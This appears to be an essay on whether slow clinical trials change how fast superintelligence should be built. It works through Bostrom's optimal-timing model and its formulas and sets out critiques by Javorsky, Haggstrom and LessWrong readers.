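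They say the first view often ignores organisational and regulatory obstacles, and they link to Amodei's forecast of a compressed century as an example of it. That is unfair to Amodei, who lists those obstacles in the same essay and proposed ways to reduce them five months before their article. He and they recommend similar work and disagree mainly about how quickly institutions will respond once AI produces impressive results.

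The FDA acted very quickly on AZT and Moderna's vaccine. In both cases, many people were dying and the trial had shown a large benefit within months. The FDA would probably act about as quickly on an AI-designed cure for a common, deadly cancer.

Medicine can be slow to act on good results. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, to stomach ulcers. By the end of the decade, trials had shown that killing it usually stopped ulcers from coming back. But an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health didn't recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994, and many doctors took years longer to adopt them. Ulcers rarely kill, and existing drugs relieved the symptoms, so there was less pressure to change.

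Institutions can also return to old habits after an emergency. Moderna's fast recruitment in 2020 didn't become normal, and trials took longer to enrol patients in 2025 than in 2024. The American reforms of 2026 respond more to competition from China than to any AI-designed cure. That competition may continue to help, because a company with a very good drug can test it wherever the rules let trials start soonest, and patients elsewhere will ask why they have to wait.

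## What the answer means for how fast to build advanced AI

If superintelligence would soon cure most diseases, every year without it means deaths that it could have prevented. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, mostly from disease and old age. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, says on its podcast that people who want to build AI as fast as possible call these deaths an "invisible graveyard". But superintelligence might also kill everyone, and more time for safety research could make that less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to need few experiments, yet they want governments to ban it because they think it would almost certainly cause human extinction.

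The length of the wait for medical experiments affects how much people would lose by delaying AI.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

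In his simplest version, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, building it immediately raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said he didn't mean a 97% risk was acceptable, since this version ignores many things that matter.

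People could also build superintelligence later, when it is safer. Bostrom's fuller model assumes that 2.5% of people die each year until then, while safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. The delay that gives people now alive the longest average life is

best delay = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 8.1 months.

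Launching today would give 80% of people, on average, the long life. After a year's delay, about 97.5% of people would still be alive and the chance of a safe launch would be 82%, so the average would again be 80%. Waiting 8.1 months therefore adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, so the exact number of months matters very little.

The model assumes the death rate falls on the day of launch. Yet elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce deaths, because many new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. He may think superintelligence could avoid these delays, but he doesn't argue for that view.

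### Adding a wait for trials

Suppose that cures arrive ten years after superintelligence. Delaying AI by a year still delays the cures by a year, but at Bostrom's death rate, 22% of people now alive would die during the ten-year wait even without the delay. The delay therefore deprives 1.9% of today's population of the cures, compared with 2.5% if cures arrived at the same time as superintelligence. The actual share might not be lower than 2.5%, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older.

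Adding the wait to Bostrom's formulas, with the same 20% risk falling by a tenth each year, gives:

| Wait between launch and cures | Share of people who survive the wait | Best delay before launch | Best delay if each year of life counts 3% less than the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 10 years | 78% | 9.0 months | 5.9 years |
| 30 years | 47% | 11.7 months | 14.1 years |

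If people value all future years equally, even a 30-year wait for medical advances after launch hardly changes the best launch date. The wait makes a successful launch less valuable, but it also reduces what people lose by delaying the launch. The wait matters much more for people who care less about the distant future, because most of the extra life comes too late to count for much, while a catastrophe would still take away the next few decades.

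Two other assumptions matter more than the wait for trials, and one is how much medicine eventually achieves. Bostrom considers a case in which superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, perhaps because ageing remains unsolved. In that case, launching immediately is better than never launching only if the risk is below 33%. By his formula, the best delay at a 20% risk rises from 8.1 months to almost 11 years, even if medicine improves on the day of launch.

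The other assumption is a death rate of 2.5% a year, which Bostrom chose because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. The actual rate is only about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million deaths a year, because most people are young enough to have a low risk of dying soon. The model therefore greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Using 0.75% in the formula gives a best delay of about 11 years, or somewhat less if the calculation allows for people getting older.

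The wait for trials also affects who benefits from an early launch. Bostrom argues that old and sick people should generally want superintelligence sooner than young and healthy people, because they have less time to wait for it to become safer. But about a fifth of people in their early nineties die each year, so at most one in nine would survive a ten-year wait for a treatment for ageing. Launching a year earlier would make little difference to people that old. People with diseases that allow quick trials could gain more, as AIDS patients did with AZT.

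### What people could do during a pause

Some medical research doesn't need superintelligence and could continue during a pause in AI development. Suppose a drug against ageing needs a superintelligence to design it and a surrogate endpoint that takes eight years to validate. If researchers start validating the surrogate today and superintelligence arrives in four years, validation will take another four. Delaying superintelligence by a year or two wouldn't delay the drug, provided that designing it is quick.

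The same is partly true if trials are slow because hospitals can't run enough of them. Imagine that superintelligence designs 1,000 promising drugs on its first day. Hospitals can test 100 drugs a year now, and will be able to test 200 a year from next year. Ignoring the length of each trial, which is the same either way:

- If superintelligence arrives today, hospitals test 100 drugs in the first year and the other 900 over the next four and a half years, so they finish after 5.5 years.
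- If it arrives a year later, they test 200 a year from the start and finish 6 years from now.

The one-year pause therefore delays the first drugs by a year but the last drug by only six months, because hospitals expand their capacity during the pause. If they had stayed at 100 a year, the last drug would also have been a year late.

A pause would be even better for patients if it caused hospitals to expand, since testing all 1,000 drugs at the old rate would take ten years. But governments can expand trial capacity without pausing AI, and the reforms Teslo wants would be valuable either way.

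Bostrom would prefer to pause after people have built a very capable AI but before they fully release it, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks safety research would advance fastest then, because researchers could study the actual system. He adds that specialised uses of such an AI might produce medical breakthroughs without full release. If an isolated system designed drugs and doctors began testing them, much of the wait for trials could overlap with the pause. Doctors would need to check the designs very carefully, because researchers wouldn't yet trust the AI.

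### Whether superintelligence is what medicine lacks

In *AI vs Cancer* (2026), the physician Emilia Javorsky disputes the idea that curing cancer requires superintelligence. She works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. The institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* summarises her view that biology's complexity, poor data and incentives limit progress more than a lack of intelligence does.

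Javorsky told Harris that medicine already has more scientists than it can supply with laboratories and experiments. She cited an estimate that medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s, while the number of new treatments has stayed flat. The 73-day figure can't be a good measure of useful knowledge, because knowledge would then grow 32-fold every year. But her general point fits Eroom's law, the long decline in new drugs per dollar of research.

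The surplus of scientists is good evidence that hiring more wouldn't help much under present conditions, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might choose much better experiments or find cheaper ways to run them. Javorsky replies that biology, unlike mathematics and physics, has no basic rules for AI to reason from, and that there is too little good data to make up for this. Miller objects to simulating the body for similar reasons.

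She also worries about funding. She estimates spending on superintelligence and its infrastructure at more than $540 billion in 2026, compared with $7.2 billion a year for the US National Cancer Institute, and says that venture funding for biotechnology is at a ten-year low. The comparison leaves out drug companies' large spending on cancer research. Most of the AI money would also not have gone to medicine otherwise, since investors expect AI to earn profits in many industries. But if AI is drawing investors away from biotechnology, the race could delay some treatments while speeding up others.

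Javorsky wants more support for specialised medical AI systems that read mammograms, predict whether a drug is toxic or help surgeons see whether they have removed a whole tumour. Small companies and universities build many of these, and a pause on superintelligence need not stop that work. If such tools can provide most of AI's medical benefits, patients would lose much less from a pause than Bostrom's model implies.

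Delaying superintelligence could still lead to many deaths, even if it wouldn't cure cancer and isn't what medicine needs most. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If superintelligence led to treatments that prevented just 5% of those deaths, getting the treatments a year later would mean about 500,000 more deaths.

AI companies don't yet have a cure to support their side either. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* quotes Amodei as saying that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

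### Replies to Bostrom

Many critics object to leaving out future generations. One reader on LessWrong recalculated the example with a 20% risk, assuming people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. The best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. By then, the risk of catastrophe would be about 6%, and average life expectancy would still be about 1,000 years.

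Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethical theory, but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others. He added that governments already give much more weight to the needs of current citizens than to those of people who might live in the distant future.

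Even someone who cares only about people now alive might want to wait longer than the model suggests. Jan Kulveit pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom discusses love for children, but says that love for parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, might roughly cancel out its effect.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He argues that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He agrees that safe superintelligence would offer excellent prospects for much longer lives. But he disagrees with Bostrom about who may take the risk, so faster medical progress alone wouldn't change his mind.

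Another reader asked why everyone should expect to receive the treatments. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got to live 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. This is an extreme case, since new drugs usually get cheaper once patents expire, but slow distribution would add a further delay after trials.

Bostrom accepts that extending life by other means would be a reason to wait. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Bostrom also models a pause after people have built the AI, with safety research advancing fastest at the start of the pause. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If other medicine had already cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best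 pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 for people who give more weight to the distant future.

A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medicine is, although he models safety research in great detail. Others suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He also says that ageing research has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible.

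Slow trials would also hold back the alternatives to superintelligence. An anti-ageing drug discovered by human scientists would need the same years of testing as one designed by an AI. People who want to delay superintelligence have a strong reason to support faster trials, because many people now alive would survive a long delay only if medicine developed without it reaches them in time.
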